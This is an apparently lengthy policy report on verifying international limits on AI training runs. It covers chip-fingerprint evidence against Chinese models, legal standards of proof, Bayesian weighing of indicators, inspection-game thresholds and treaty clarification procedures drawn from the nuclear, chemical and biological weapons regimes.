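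Moonshot faced a similar accusation in July 2026, days after it released Kimi K3, a model that scored more than six points above its best earlier one. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said Moonshot had used Blackwell chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", and had distilled Anthropic's Fable model. Moonshot did not reply to requests for comment, and Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House, according to Stan (2026), in *White House*. Both claims can be true, but the more K3 learned from Fable, the less computation Moonshot needed to achieve the jump. However, Anthropic had released Fable only five weeks before K3, so it probably influenced only the last stages of training.

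Unemployment Labs published technical evidence on 12 November 2026 in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a report by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers. A chip divides the work of generating them among its processing units, so the number of units affects where each random number ends up. Training changes most of these numbers but leaves a few alone, such as those for words that never appear in the training data. DePue could tell which type of chip had produced the unchanged numbers by recreating them.

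*В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that a Blackwell chip exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of numbers in DeepSeek's V4-Flash, while an H100 reproduced none. The result was reversed for the older V3, which fits DeepSeek's statement that it used H800s. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. DePue found matches with Blackwell in six models, including V4-Pro and Kimi K3.

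This is strong evidence about the chips that created the starting numbers. It doesn't prove that the same chips did the training, and the report's findings "do not establish where the chips were located", as quoted in The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. DeepSeek could have rented them abroad, which was apparently legal at the time. A US rule that took effect a week after the report now requires licences for large amounts of such computing. There is still no public evidence for the official's claim about Inner Mongolia.

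Outside checks are also incomplete. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the results, but he has not named them. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that, by mid-November, the public code lacked data for V4-Pro and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. Now that the method is public, a developer can defeat it by generating the starting numbers on a different machine.

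Investigators who looked only for jumps in capability would have suspected the wrong DeepSeek model. R1 made the large jump, but the evidence points to a small training run on older chips. V4-Pro, the model with the Blackwell fingerprint, scored less than three points above DeepSeek's model of the previous December. V4-Pro also may not have needed a run above 10^26 FLOP. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* reports an estimate that it was trained on 3,000 Blackwell chips, though the researchers have little confidence in that figure. If each chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, 3,000 of them would take more than a year to reach 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic.

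## How much evidence is enough, and for what

State A may now have three indicators against State B: a building with unexplained power use, chips missing from State B's declaration, and a new model that is better than expected. Each could have an innocent explanation. Whether they are enough evidence depends on which of four decisions State A is making.

Asking State B about the suspected run is the least harmful response, since an innocent state would lose little more than the staff time needed to answer. An inspection may expose commercial or military secrets. A finding of violation damages State B's reputation and is hard to take back. Retaliation, such as cutting off its chip supply, could start a conflict over something that never happened. State A should therefore be willing to ask on weak evidence but retaliate only on strong evidence. International bodies roughly follow this pattern,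 though they almost never state the required strength of evidence in numbers.

### What the International Court of Justice requires

The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states that accept its jurisdiction. Neither its Statute nor its Rules set a standard of proof, so the parties learn which standard the judges applied when they read the judgment. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) distinguishes three levels. Prima facie evidence is enough to raise an issue that the other side then has to answer. A preponderance of evidence outweighs the other side's evidence. Proof beyond reasonable doubt is the highest level.

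The Corfu Channel case shows how much the choice of accusation matters. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters. Britain argued that two Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance, and produced a witness who had seen mines being loaded onto the ships days earlier. The International Court of Justice (1949) sent experts to the port, but decided that his testimony did not prove where those mines had gone and that "a charge of such exceptional gravity" needed more certainty. Britain also argued that Yugoslavia was Albania's ally and the only neighbouring state with mines of the same German type. The judges found the claim about the mine type unproven and thought the alliance showed nothing about the mines.

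Britain won on a lesser claim, that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn ships. Albania watched the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers that May. Laying the mines would have taken more than two hours, and the nearest one was 500 metres from the shore. Albania protested when the British swept the minefield, but it did not protest about the mines. State A could also bring a lesser claim. Even if it cannot prove that State B's government ordered a hidden run, it may be able to prove that the government left thousands of chips off its declaration.

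The International Court of Justice (2007) applied two standards of proof in one case. Bosnia had accused Serbia of genocide during the war of the 1990s and asked the judges to decide on the balance of probabilities, while Serbia wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Court required "fully conclusive" evidence of genocide and of Serbia's responsibility for it. For the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent or punish genocide, it required a high level of certainty suited to the seriousness of the charge. The judges found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica and that Serbia had failed to prevent it, but not that Serbia had committed it.

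Bosnia had also argued that the pattern of atrocities across the country proved an intention to destroy a people. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), a pattern counts as proof of intent only if it could point only to that intent. State A's three indicators would fail that test as long as ordinary commercial growth could explain them. A court might require less proof in a dispute about computing than in one about genocide, but how much less is unknown.

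The judges also said that they are cautious about material that a party has prepared for the case or that comes from a single source. They prefer records made at the time of the events by people with direct knowledge, and statements that go against the speaker's own interest. They would therefore trust a data centre's job logs more readily than an intelligence summary written to support State A's accusation.

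### Investigators and governments

Investigators can use a lower standard of proof if somebody else makes the final decision. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a team that identifies who carried out chemical attacks in Syria. The team needs "reasonable grounds", which the OPCW (2020) defines as enough reliable information for an ordinarily prudent person to believe that someone was involved. The OPCW compares this standard with reasonable suspicion and with the standard for an international arrest warrant. The team establishes facts but has no authority to rule that a state broke the chemical weapons ban.

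In practice the team seems to do far more than the definition requires. In its first report, it concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin twice and chlorine once on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, and described this as the only conclusion the evidence could reasonably support. The team thought such attacks needed orders from the top, but did not name a chain of command because it had too little evidence for one. For its fifth report (OPCW, 2026), on a chlorine attack in 2016, the team worked from March 2024 to December 2025, going through more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data on 13 samples, and checking whether someone could have staged the scene. An investigation that long could support a finding about a training run, but it would end too late to stop the run.

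Reasonable grounds would probably not win a case at the International Court of Justice. In the Bosnian case, its judges gave no weight to decisions the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal had made at this level of proof, such as issuing arrest warrants or letting a prosecution continue. They noted that one defendant's genocide charge had survived a motion to dismiss in 2005, but the tribunal acquitted him of genocide the next year. A political body may require less proof than a court. In 2011 the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Syria in non-compliance after inspectors judged a bombed building "very likely" to have been a reactor.

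The United States makes its own judgments about whether other countries comply with arms control agreements and publishes them annually. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) uses "violation" when the government has determined that a state broke a binding agreement. It uses "compliance concern" when there is reason to think a state may have done so but the facts or the law are still uncertain. This distinction is useful because it lets a government put a suspicion on record without claiming to have proved it. But the report gives no standard for how sure officials must be before a concern becomes a violation. The same government collects the intelligence, interprets the treaty and announces the result, and it also reports that the United States complied with all its own obligations.

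### Who has to prove it

In both cases before the International Court of Justice, the accusing state had the burden of proof. Bosnia asked the judges to shift that burden to Serbia on some points because Serbia had blacked out parts of its defence council's records as military secrets. The judges did not shift it or order Serbia to hand over the full text. They noted that Bosnia already had a great deal of other evidence.

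The burden of proof also doesn't shift to the accused state just because something happened on its territory. The Corfu Channel judges were clear about this, but they added two qualifications that would help State A. The accused state may have to explain what happened, and can't simply reply that it knows nothing. And because outsiders have no access to the territory, they may rely more on circumstantial evidence, provided the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt.

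Silence is harder to interpret. The judges held Albania's failure to open an inquiry into the mines against it, whereas the OPCW team decided to infer nothing from Syria's refusal to cooperate. The team's caution seems right for an AI dispute in which State B has real secrets to protect. If State B would be just as likely to refuse to open its data centres whether it was innocent or guilty, State A can't infer guilt from a refusal.

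The parties could also write the burden of proof into the agreement. It would be unfair to make State B prove that there is no hidden run anywhere in its territory, since no amount of evidence could do that. But once State A has shown that State B received certain chips, it seems reasonable to make State B account for them, since only State B has the delivery records and the broken boards.

### Adding up the indicators

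Legal standards describe how sure somebody has to be. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, helps State A work out how sure it should be. The rule is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if there was a violation than if there was none. The numbers here and in the rest of the section are illustrative, since nobody has measured such ratios for hidden training runs. Suppose that State A starts with a 2% chance that State B is hiding a run, or odds of 2 to 98. It gives the unexplained power use a ratio of 5, the missing chips a ratio of 4 and the jump in capability a ratio of 2. If the three indicators are independent, it can multiply them:

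2/98 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 80/98 ≈ 0.82

0.82 ÷ (1 + 0.82) ≈ 45%

An example with 10,000 cases, 200 of which involve a hidden run, may make this easier to see. Suppose unexplained power use turns up in 50% of the guilty cases and 10% of the innocent ones, missing chips in 40% and 10%, and a jump in capability in 40% and 20%. These percentages give the same three ratios.

| Cases that show | Hidden run | Innocent | Chance of a hidden run |
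|---|---|---|---|
| Anything or nothing | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Unexplained power use | 100 | 980 | 9% |
| Missing chips as well | 40 | 98 | 29% |
| A jump in capability as well | 16 | 20 | 45% |

The weak point is the assumption that the three indicators are independent. Suppose a company in State B has a popular chatbot and is rapidly expanding its inference capacity. It opens new data halls before updating their declared power use, falls behind on the paperwork for new chips, and uses the extra capacity to let its model reason for longer, which raises the model's scores. One innocent expansion has then produced all three indicators, and State A has in effect counted the same fact three times.

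If such expansions mean that 98 of the 9,800 innocent cases show all three signs, instead of 20, the joint likelihood ratio falls from 40 to 8:

2/98 × 8 ≈ 0.16

0.16 ÷ (1 + 0.16) ≈ 14%

State A has the same evidence in both calculations. The results differ, at 45% and 14%, only because the calculations assume different rates at which innocent states produce the same evidence. State A may therefore learn most by investigating the chatbot's sales figures. A fourth indicator that the same expansion would also produce, such as hiring more engineers, would add very little.

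### When the evidence justifies acting

Even a reliable probability doesn't tell State A what to do. For that it has to compare the costs of two mistakes. Let p be the chance of a violation. If State A acts, it risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. If it holds back, it risks missing a violation, with an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Acting is better when the first of these is smaller, and rearranging gives the threshold:

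p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Suppose State A thinks that missing a violation would be three times as bad as inspecting an innocent state. It should then demand an inspection if the probability of a violation is above 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%. An analyst who estimates that probability at 45% should recommend the inspection, and one who estimates it at 14% should not. Two analysts can reach these opposite recommendations even if they agree on every observation and on how bad each mistake would be, because they disagree about whether the indicators share a cause.

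The other decisions have different costs and therefore different thresholds. The costs in each row below are relative to each other and can't be compared between rows:

| Decision | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of holding back wrongly | Threshold | At 14% | At 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 1 | 19 | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Inspect | 1 | 3 | 25% | No | Yes |
| Find a violation | 9 | 1 | 90% | No | No |
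| Retaliate | 19 | 1 | 95% | No | No |

Given these figures, State A should raise the question regardless of which analyst is right, and the answer may help show which one is. The chemical weapons treaty has a similarly low bar for raising a problem, since the OPCW's staff must tell its council about any "doubts, ambiguities or uncertainties" over compliance.

The last row is the most open to argument. Holding back does little harm only if State A can act later, and a government that expects a hidden run to give State B a permanent lead would set the threshold much lower. The harm from a false alarm also depends on how State A retaliates. In 2023, after accusing Russia of violating New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, the United States began withholding data and blocking Russian inspections. According to the U.S. Department of State, the United States kept to the treaty's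 limits on weapons and offered to reverse these measures if Russia complied again. If a reversible response lowers the harm from a false alarm from 19 to 3, the threshold falls from 95% to 75%.

### Secret evidence

Some of State A's best evidence may come from spies or intercepted messages that it can't reveal. Some findings of the American compliance report may appear only in its secret annexes. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised an earlier edition for offering little evidence. Liang notes that in August 2019 the department expressed only "concerns" about China's testing-related activities, whereas the accusation of February 2026 was direct. The Polish Institute of International Affairs, or PISM (2026), pointed out that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the 2026 accusation.

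A third country that can't see State A's secret file has to judge the accusation by how much more likely State A would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose State A would accuse State B in 80% of cases where B is guilty and, through error or hostility, in 40% of cases where B is innocent. The likelihood ratio is then only 2, so if the third country started with a 2% probability that B was guilty, it should move to about 4%, however good the evidence in the file is. Secret evidence can be enough for State A to ask a question or request an inspection, but it will do little to persuade others until inspectors or independent experts have tested it.

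### When the accused can adapt

So far State B's chance of cheating has been fixed. But State B can read the agreement, work out how likely inspectors are to catch it, and use that to decide whether to cheat. Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty helped develop the theory of inspection games, largely for nuclear safeguards. It treats the inspector and the inspected state as players who each respond to what the other is likely to do.

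Inspectors face a trade-off between false alarms and missed violations. In the chip inventory example, independent counting errors at 200 sites typically left the national total wrong by about 1,400 chips. If these errors follow a bell curve and State B is thinking of hiding 5,000 chips, the results depend on how large a shortfall inspectors will tolerate:

| Shortfall that raises an alarm | False alarm if State B is honest | Miss if State B hides 5,000 chips |
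|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 8% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 2% | 8% |
| 4,000 | 0.2% | 24% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other, while more accurate counting reduces both. If the typical counting error were 700 chips instead of 1,400, a threshold of 2,500 chips would bring the rate of each kind of mistake below 0.1%.

Which row is best depends on what would deter State B. Ignoring false alarms, cheating doesn't pay if:

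chance of detection > gain from cheating ÷ (gain from cheating + penalty if caught)

If the penalty is four times the gain, a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. The loosest threshold in the table catches 76% of such attempts, so inspectors could use it and almost never accuse an honest state. But if the gain is nine times the penalty, deterrence requires a 90% chance of detection, and only the two stricter thresholds reach that. False alarms also weaken deterrence if they bring penalties, because a state that expects punishment anyway has less reason to be honest.

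State B could also hide fewer chips, but a threshold doesn't have to catch thefts that are too small to be useful. If State B took 2,000 H100s, the loosest threshold would catch it only 8% of the time. At the speeds used earlier, though, those chips would need about four years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

The same reasoning applies to the number of inspections. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley's War on the Rocks article describes both figures as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, since no seismologist had produced either. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Suppose there were 20 ambiguous tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random. A secret test among them would have a 15% chance of being inspected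 under the Soviet figure and a 35% chance under the American one. If deterring a test required a 20% chance of inspection, three inspections a year would have been too few and seven more than enough.

State A may also do better by committing in advance to a rate of inspection. If it decides each time whether an inspection is worth the trouble, it will be tempted to stop once State B seems honest, and State B can then start cheating. The usual solution of this game has both sides acting partly at random, so some cheating continues. If State A instead announces a rate slightly above the deterrent level and sticks to it, State B does best to comply. Game theorists call this inspector leadership.

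### Agreeing on thresholds before a dispute

The obvious objection to this arithmetic is that rival governments won't agree on the inputs. A trusting government that starts at 0.5% instead of 2% reaches only 17% even if the three indicators are independent. A suspicious one that starts at 10% reaches 47% even if they share a cause. With a threshold of 25%, only the suspicious government would inspect, whether or not the indicators are independent, though both would have reasoned correctly from their starting estimates.

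States would find it even harder to agree on how bad a missed run or a false alarm would be. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda with James McKeon, 2026) warns that governments struggle to stop thinking about worst cases when a technology could do great harm. In AI, those include a rival reaching a critical capability first. If State A believes that a missed run would be 999 times as bad as a false alarm, its threshold for acting is a 0.1% probability of a hidden run. It started with an estimate of 2%, so it would act against State B without any evidence.

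The best reply is that the parties don't need to agree on probabilities during a dispute if they have already agreed on what will trigger each step. The IAEA works partly in this way. Its inspectors aim to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material in time to respond, and for plutonium the figure is 8 kg. Daley's scheme takes the same approach to breaches and their consequences. For the reference agreement, the triggers might be:

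- An undeclared site drawing more than 10 MW entitles any party to an explanation.
- A shortfall of more than 3,000 chips that State B can't explain within 30 days entitles inspectors to visit.
- Only job logs, a matching set of undeclared chips or similarly direct evidence can support a finding of violation.

A government may accept such rules more readily before a dispute, when it doesn't yet know whether it will be the accuser or the accused. The numbers still depend on judgements about probabilities and consequences, but the parties make those judgements only once, and nobody has to estimate publicly how likely State B is to be honest.

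State B can stay just below a fixed trigger, and a limit of 3,000 chips becomes too generous as chips get faster, so the parties would have to revise it regularly. The parties also cannot foresee every kind of evidence. Few negotiators would have thought of identifying a chip from a model's leftover random numbers, for example. Triggers are most useful for questions and inspections, where a mistake does little harm. They are much less useful for retaliation, because a government that thinks its survival is at stake is unlikely to wait for a threshold it agreed to years earlier.

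## Asking for an explanation: clarification procedures

In a clarification request, State A describes what it has seen and State B has to explain it. The request doesn't claim that anyone broke the rules, as an accusation does, or give anyone the right to enter a site, as an inspection does. In February 2026, DiNanno accused China of having conducted a nuclear test, and China could only deny it or confess. If he had instead asked what happened near Lop Nur on 22 June 2020, China could have offered mining records or its own seismic data without conceding anything.

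### The procedure in the test-ban treaty

Article IV of the CTBT gives a worried state several ways to ask for an explanation. It can write directly to the state concerned, which then has 48 hours to reply, and the two can keep the exchange to themselves. The worried state can also ask the Director-General, who heads the treaty's technical secretariat, for any relevant information the secretariat holds. *Article IV*, a commentary that gives the American reading of the treaty, notes, however, that the secretariat has no power to state conclusions about compliance.

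The most formal route is for a state to send its question through the Executive Council, a body of 51 member states. The Council has 24 hours to forward the question, the questioned state has 48 hours to answer, and the Council has another 24 hours to pass the answer back, for a maximum of four days. The Council must tell every other party about the exchange. If the answer is inadequate, the state that asked can have the Council ask again. If the second answer is also inadequate, that state can call a Council meeting, which may recommend measures that include sanctions.

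A state may also skip clarification and request an inspection at once. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024), a study from the London treaty-verification organisation VERTIC, reports that the negotiators argued about this for three years. Israel, India and Pakistan were among those who wanted clarification to come first. Others feared that a guilty state would use the exchange to stall while the short-lived traces of an explosion disappeared.

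Under the compromise, a state that requests an inspection must report what clarification it obtained or explain why it didn't seek any. The Director-General then asks the accused state for an explanation while the Council considers the request. The accused state has 72 hours to answer and the Council must decide within 96 hours, so if the accused state delays, the Council may vote without hearing from it.

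The treaty is not in force, so no state can use these procedures. The United States has no right under it to an answer from China within 48 hours.

The procedure might not work well even if the treaty entered into force now. The monitoring network is nearly complete and the treaty's organisation has rehearsed inspections in large field exercises, but Chalmers and Wingo found that clarification had received far less attention. A working group began drafting guidelines, forms and template letters in 2002, shelved them a year later and had not returned to them by 2024. It is still unclear what information the secretariat should supply, or when a state has made the "every effort" to resolve a concern that the treaty calls for.

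Chalmers and Wingo don't recommend a strict rulebook because they worry that states would follow the rules in bad faith and that a long procedure would obstruct inspections. They would prefer the signatories to discuss what they expect clarification to achieve, and to start building confidence now through voluntary visits to old test sites. Their worry about obstruction is reasonable, but some rules, such as a one-page form listing what a request must contain, would not cause delays.

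### Experience with chemical weapons

The chemical weapons treaty has been in force since 1997, so states have had time to try its procedure. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives a state ten days to reply to a request for clarification. The reply must contain enough information to answer the concern and explain how that information resolves it. If the reply falls short, the treaty's council can have experts examine the data. If the concern is still unresolved 60 days after it went to the council, the state that raised it can request a special session of all the parties.

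In the treaty's early years, Britain often sought the kind of clarification Article IX provides for, but did so informally and confidentially, without invoking the article. According to Britain's 2003 account, which Chalmers and Wingo quote, it wrote to several states about gaps and oddities in their declarations. The states generally replied in writing, and most then discussed the matter with British officials. Some corrected their declarations or invited the British to visit a facility. A few doubts remained because nobody had accurate information about past activities any more.

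Formal requests have gone much worse. In 2021, 45 states invoked the article over the poisoning of Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, after the OPCW confirmed that the poison was a Novichok nerve agent. They asked what Russia had done about the incident and avoided asking whether the Russian state was responsible, which gave Russia a chance to disown the attack. Russia instead questioned whether anyone had poisoned him with Novichok, published confidential correspondence and asked its own questions. In October 2023, Germany and six other states asked directly whether Russia had used riot control agents, such as tear gas, in combat in Ukraine. Russia said no and sent Germany a request in return. Neither exchange had settled anything by May 2024.

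The seriousness of the charge probably matters more than whether the question is asked quietly or formally. Britain's quiet questions worked better than the formal ones, but they were mostly about paperwork, whereas the formal ones were about alleged attacks that a guilty government would have every reason to deny. After the Novichok attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain avoided the formal procedure and asked Russia for an explanation through diplomatic channels. This worked no better than the formal requests had, and Russia complained that Britain should have invoked Article IX.

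This is fairly encouraging for the reference agreement. The test-ban treaty requires no routine declarations, so most questions under it would be about a possible nuclear explosion. Under the reference agreement, which requires chip declarations, many questions would be about late paperwork or a warehouse missing from a list. Governments that had settled dozens of these minor questions would at least know whom to contact about a suspected run.

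### The US-Soviet commission

The United States and the Soviet Union raised such questions in the Standing Consultative Commission, a permanent body set up under the 1972 ABM Treaty, which limited defences against ballistic missiles. Each government sent a commissioner and advisers, who met at least twice a year in Geneva without judges or neutral staff. Either side could raise an ambiguous situation, and the other decided how much information to volunteer. Neither could publish the proceedings without the other's consent.

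Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, defended this secrecy in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). He said it had made the exchanges fairly candid and contributed substantially to the commission's success. He admitted that it went against the American preference for openness, but noted that the government had told several congressional committees about the understandings it reached. *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)*, an official American description, also credits privacy with "direct and frank exchanges". A 1986 Los Angeles Times opinion article, *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, claimed that the commission had resolved questionable practices by both sides. All three accounts came from officials or defenders of the treaties, and outsiders could not check them because the proceedings were secret.

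The two-sided model becomes awkward when more states join. In 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed new *Regulations of the Standing Consultative Commission*, which were to take effect with a separate memorandum. The regulations allowed publication of the proceedings only if all the commissioners agreed. Under such a rule, a state suspected of cheating can veto any public disclosure.

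### Rules for questions about training runs

Deadlines matter more for a training run than for a nuclear test, because the run may still be going on. The table shows how much of a 10^26 FLOP run a 130 MW site could complete while State A waits, using the chips and speeds from the electricity comparison:

| Time allowed | Nvidia H100s | Google's chips, as projected for 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours (direct request under the test-ban treaty) | 7% | 21% |
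| 4 days (through its Executive Council) | 14% | 41% |
| 10 days (chemical weapons treaty) | 35% | The whole run |
| 60 days (before a special session) | Two runs | Six runs |

Yet 48 hours is very little time for a government to find out what a private company has been doing, so the agreement could set two deadlines. Within 48 hours, State B would have to say what the site is and order its operator to keep all records, since someone can delete job logs in minutes. The full answer would be due after ten days.

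A request should also have to meet a minimum standard. Neither treaty sets one for clarification, but an inspection request under the CTBT must give the approximate place and time of the event, the boundaries of the area to inspect and the data behind the suspicion. Similar requirements for clarification would prevent State A from asking what every laboratory in State B is training and then treating a refusal as a sign of guilt.

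However, a detailed request shows a guilty State B what State A can see and, by omission, what it has missed. State A can reduce this risk by disclosing only enough evidence to justify the question, preferably from commercial satellites. If it also has a customs record showing when chips arrived, it can withhold that and check State B's answer against it.

The CTBT doesn't specify what an adequate answer contains, so the standard in the chemical weapons treaty is the better model. If State B replies that the site is a commercial data centre, that may be true and would explain the power use, but it wouldn't explain what the chips were doing. State B should have to answer each question and identify something others could check, such as a delivery record or a meter reading.

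The last choice is whether to punish frivolous requests. Under the CTBT, a state that makes a frivolous inspection request may have to pay for the preparations, and may temporarily lose its right to request inspections or its seat on the Council. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a state that requests an abusive inspection may also have to pay for it. Neither treaty has a penalty for frivolous questions. Chalmers and Wingo see this as a weakness, because a state can use endless small questions to spread doubt about another's behaviour.

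Even so, penalties seem like the wrong remedy. A state that feared punishment would keep its weaker suspicions to itself until they grew stronger. Limiting the number of requests would be better. The secretariat could return any request that lacks the minimum content, and each party could be limited to a few open requests at a time. State B could send questions of its own, but they should not extend its deadline for answering State A's.

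### A model request

Suppose State A has found a site that draws about 130 MW and does not appear in State B's declaration. Its request might read:

> Commercial satellite images of a site at the attached coordinates show cooling equipment in operation from 1 to 29 March. State A estimates that the computing equipment there draws about 130 MW, probably between 93 and 182 MW. State B's chip declaration does not list the site. State A has not concluded that State B has broken the agreement. What does the site do, and who owns and operates it? If it contains covered chips, how many are there of each type, when did they arrive, and does any existing declaration include them? How much electricity did the site use each day from 1 to 29 March? Did any training run there exceed 10^26 FLOP, counted with or without the computation that generated the model's own attempts at its tasks? Did any run continue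 the training of an earlier model or share its work with another site, and if so, did the combined total exceed 10^26 FLOP? If the chips mainly did inference, which records show this? What could the secretariat examine to check each answer? Will State B preserve the site's job logs and power records from 1 January until both states agree the matter is closed?

The first question could end the dispute in a day if the site turns out to be a smelter. If it isn't, the question about chips is probably the most useful, because its answer alone could establish a violation. The electricity figures allow a rough check. With cooling and other overheads, a site with 130 MW of computing equipment should use about 3,700 to 4,400 megawatt-hours a day. If State B reports a quarter of that, either State A's estimate or State B's answer is badly wrong.

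The questions about training cover only whether a total passed the limit, so an innocent State B doesn't have to reveal the size or purpose of its models. These questions call for the count both with and without the model's own attempts because the agreement leaves open which count is correct.

### Saving face or hiding violations

If the letter is private, State B's government can halt a run by a company that has broken the rules and correct its declaration without public embarrassment, and State A can drop a mistaken suspicion just as easily. Chalmers and Wingo point out that this gets harder once a suspicion is public. The accused state then has to prove that nothing happened, and its accusers need to be very sure before they publicly back down.

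Privacy also makes it possible to bury a violation. Two governments that want a trade deal could agree to ignore a hidden run, and the other parties would never hear of it. Private talks can also drag on. In the 1980s the United States complained about a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which it said violated the ABM Treaty. Years of talks had not settled the matter when the White House, in *National Security Decision Directive 313* (Foreign Relations of the United States), instructed American delegates to the treaty's third five-year review to seek Soviet agreement to dismantle the radar. The Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar violated the treaty.

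The radar was visible to satellites, and American officials had denounced it in public, so the commission's secrecy didn't hide it. It was still standing when the talks failed, so the United States could keep pressing for its removal. A hidden training run, however, could be over before a body that meets twice a year held its next session.

The best arrangement is probably to keep the request between the two states for ten days. If the answer didn't satisfy State A, it could then take the matter to a council, which would inform all the other parties, as under the CTBT. To make a violation harder to hide, both states could deposit sealed copies of the request and the reply with the secretariat, which would release them to the other parties after a year. State B could still correct a mistake quietly, but both governments would know that the other parties would eventually read what they had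 written.

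## Allegations without inspectors: the biological weapons disputes of 1997 and 2022

If State A is not satisfied with State B's answer and takes the dispute to the other parties, someone still has to find out who is right. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has a forum for such disputes but nobody to investigate them. Governments have used the forum twice, and neither hearing reached a conclusion. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of releasing a crop pest, and in 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of military research in Ukrainian laboratories.

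### Consultation, then the Security Council

Article V of the convention obliges the parties to consult each other and cooperate when a problem arises. The text doesn't explain how, so the parties have worked out a procedure at their five-yearly review conferences. The disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders describes it in The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022). A party that receives a request for clarification has to respond. Any party can also request a formal meeting of all the parties from Britain, Russia and the United States, the three governments that administer the convention. They must hold an informal planning meeting within 30 days of the request and the formal meeting within 60.

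Article VI allows a party that finds another in breach to complain to the UN Security Council. The complaint should include all possible evidence, and every party has promised to cooperate with any investigation the Council opens. But each of the Council's five permanent members can veto a decision, so in practice the United States, Russia or China can block an investigation of itself.

Unlike the chemical weapons treaty, the convention has no standing inspectorate, only a small support unit in the UN's disarmament office. The UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged attack with biological weapons, but not suspicious work in a laboratory.

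Governments were trying to fill this gap when Cuba made its complaint. Tóth, who chaired the negotiations on a verification protocol, called verification the "missing link" in *A Window of Opportunity for the BWC Ad Hoc Group* (1997). The negotiations collapsed in 2001. A working group took up the subject again after the 2022 review conference, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. Its sixth session was due in August 2025, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025).

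The convention still appears to have no inspectors as of December 2026, and specialists are debating what to add to it. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures must cover AI-enabled risks and threats to agriculture.

### Cuba's complaint

On 21 October 1996 the crew of a Cuban airliner saw a small American plane about 300 metres above them, apparently releasing a white or greyish mist in about seven bursts. The plane, which the US State Department used to destroy drug crops, had permission to cross Cuba on its way to Grand Cayman. On 18 December the first signs of *Thrips palmi*, an insect that attacks almost every crop, appeared on a farm near the flight path. A Cuban laboratory confirmed in February that the species was new to the country. These details come from Cuba's first filing at the UN, as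 reprinted in The Militant, a socialist newspaper.

The infestation was real. A UN agriculture official reported in June 1997 that it covered about 9,000 hectares, according to a notice from the plant-protection organisation EPPO, *Further details on Thrips palmi in Cuba* (1997).

The United States replied to Cuba on 12 February 1997 that the pilot had seen the airliner, was not sure its crew had seen him, and had used a smoke generator to mark his position. In May the State Department called the accusation "deliberate disinformation". It added that on long flights the pesticide tank carried extra fuel, so the plane could not have sprayed anything.

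*Letter dated 26 June 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Cuba* (Rodríguez Parrilla, 1997) gave the UN a point-by-point rebuttal. In Cuba's recordings of the radio traffic, the pilot reported no technical problem and did not mention a close approach. Reference works did not list a smoke generator as standard equipment on that type of plane. The main fuel tanks held enough for about six and a half hours of flight and the trip took five and a half, so the plane did not need fuel in its pesticide tank.

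These points weakened the American explanation but did not refute it. A pilot crossing open sea might well want more than an hour of spare fuel, and a plane can carry equipment that isn't standard. Cuba also argued that even if the tank did hold fuel, part of the tank could have held something else, so nothing the Americans proved about the fuel would refute the accusation.

The link between the plane and the insects was the weakest part of Cuba's case. Cuban specialists judged from the number of insects that the infestation was three or four generations old in mid-December. Since a generation takes 15 to 21 days, the calculation is:

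earliest arrival: 18 December − 4 × 21 days = 25 September

latest arrival: 18 December − 3 × 15 days = 3 November

The flight falls within this period, but the insects could also have entered the province another way during those five and a half weeks. Cuba also stated in its filing that the infested potatoes had been planted 38 days earlier, which was about three weeks after the flight. Insects from the plane would have had to live on something else until then. They could have lived on weeds, which the species also eats, but Cuba did not address the gap in its filing.

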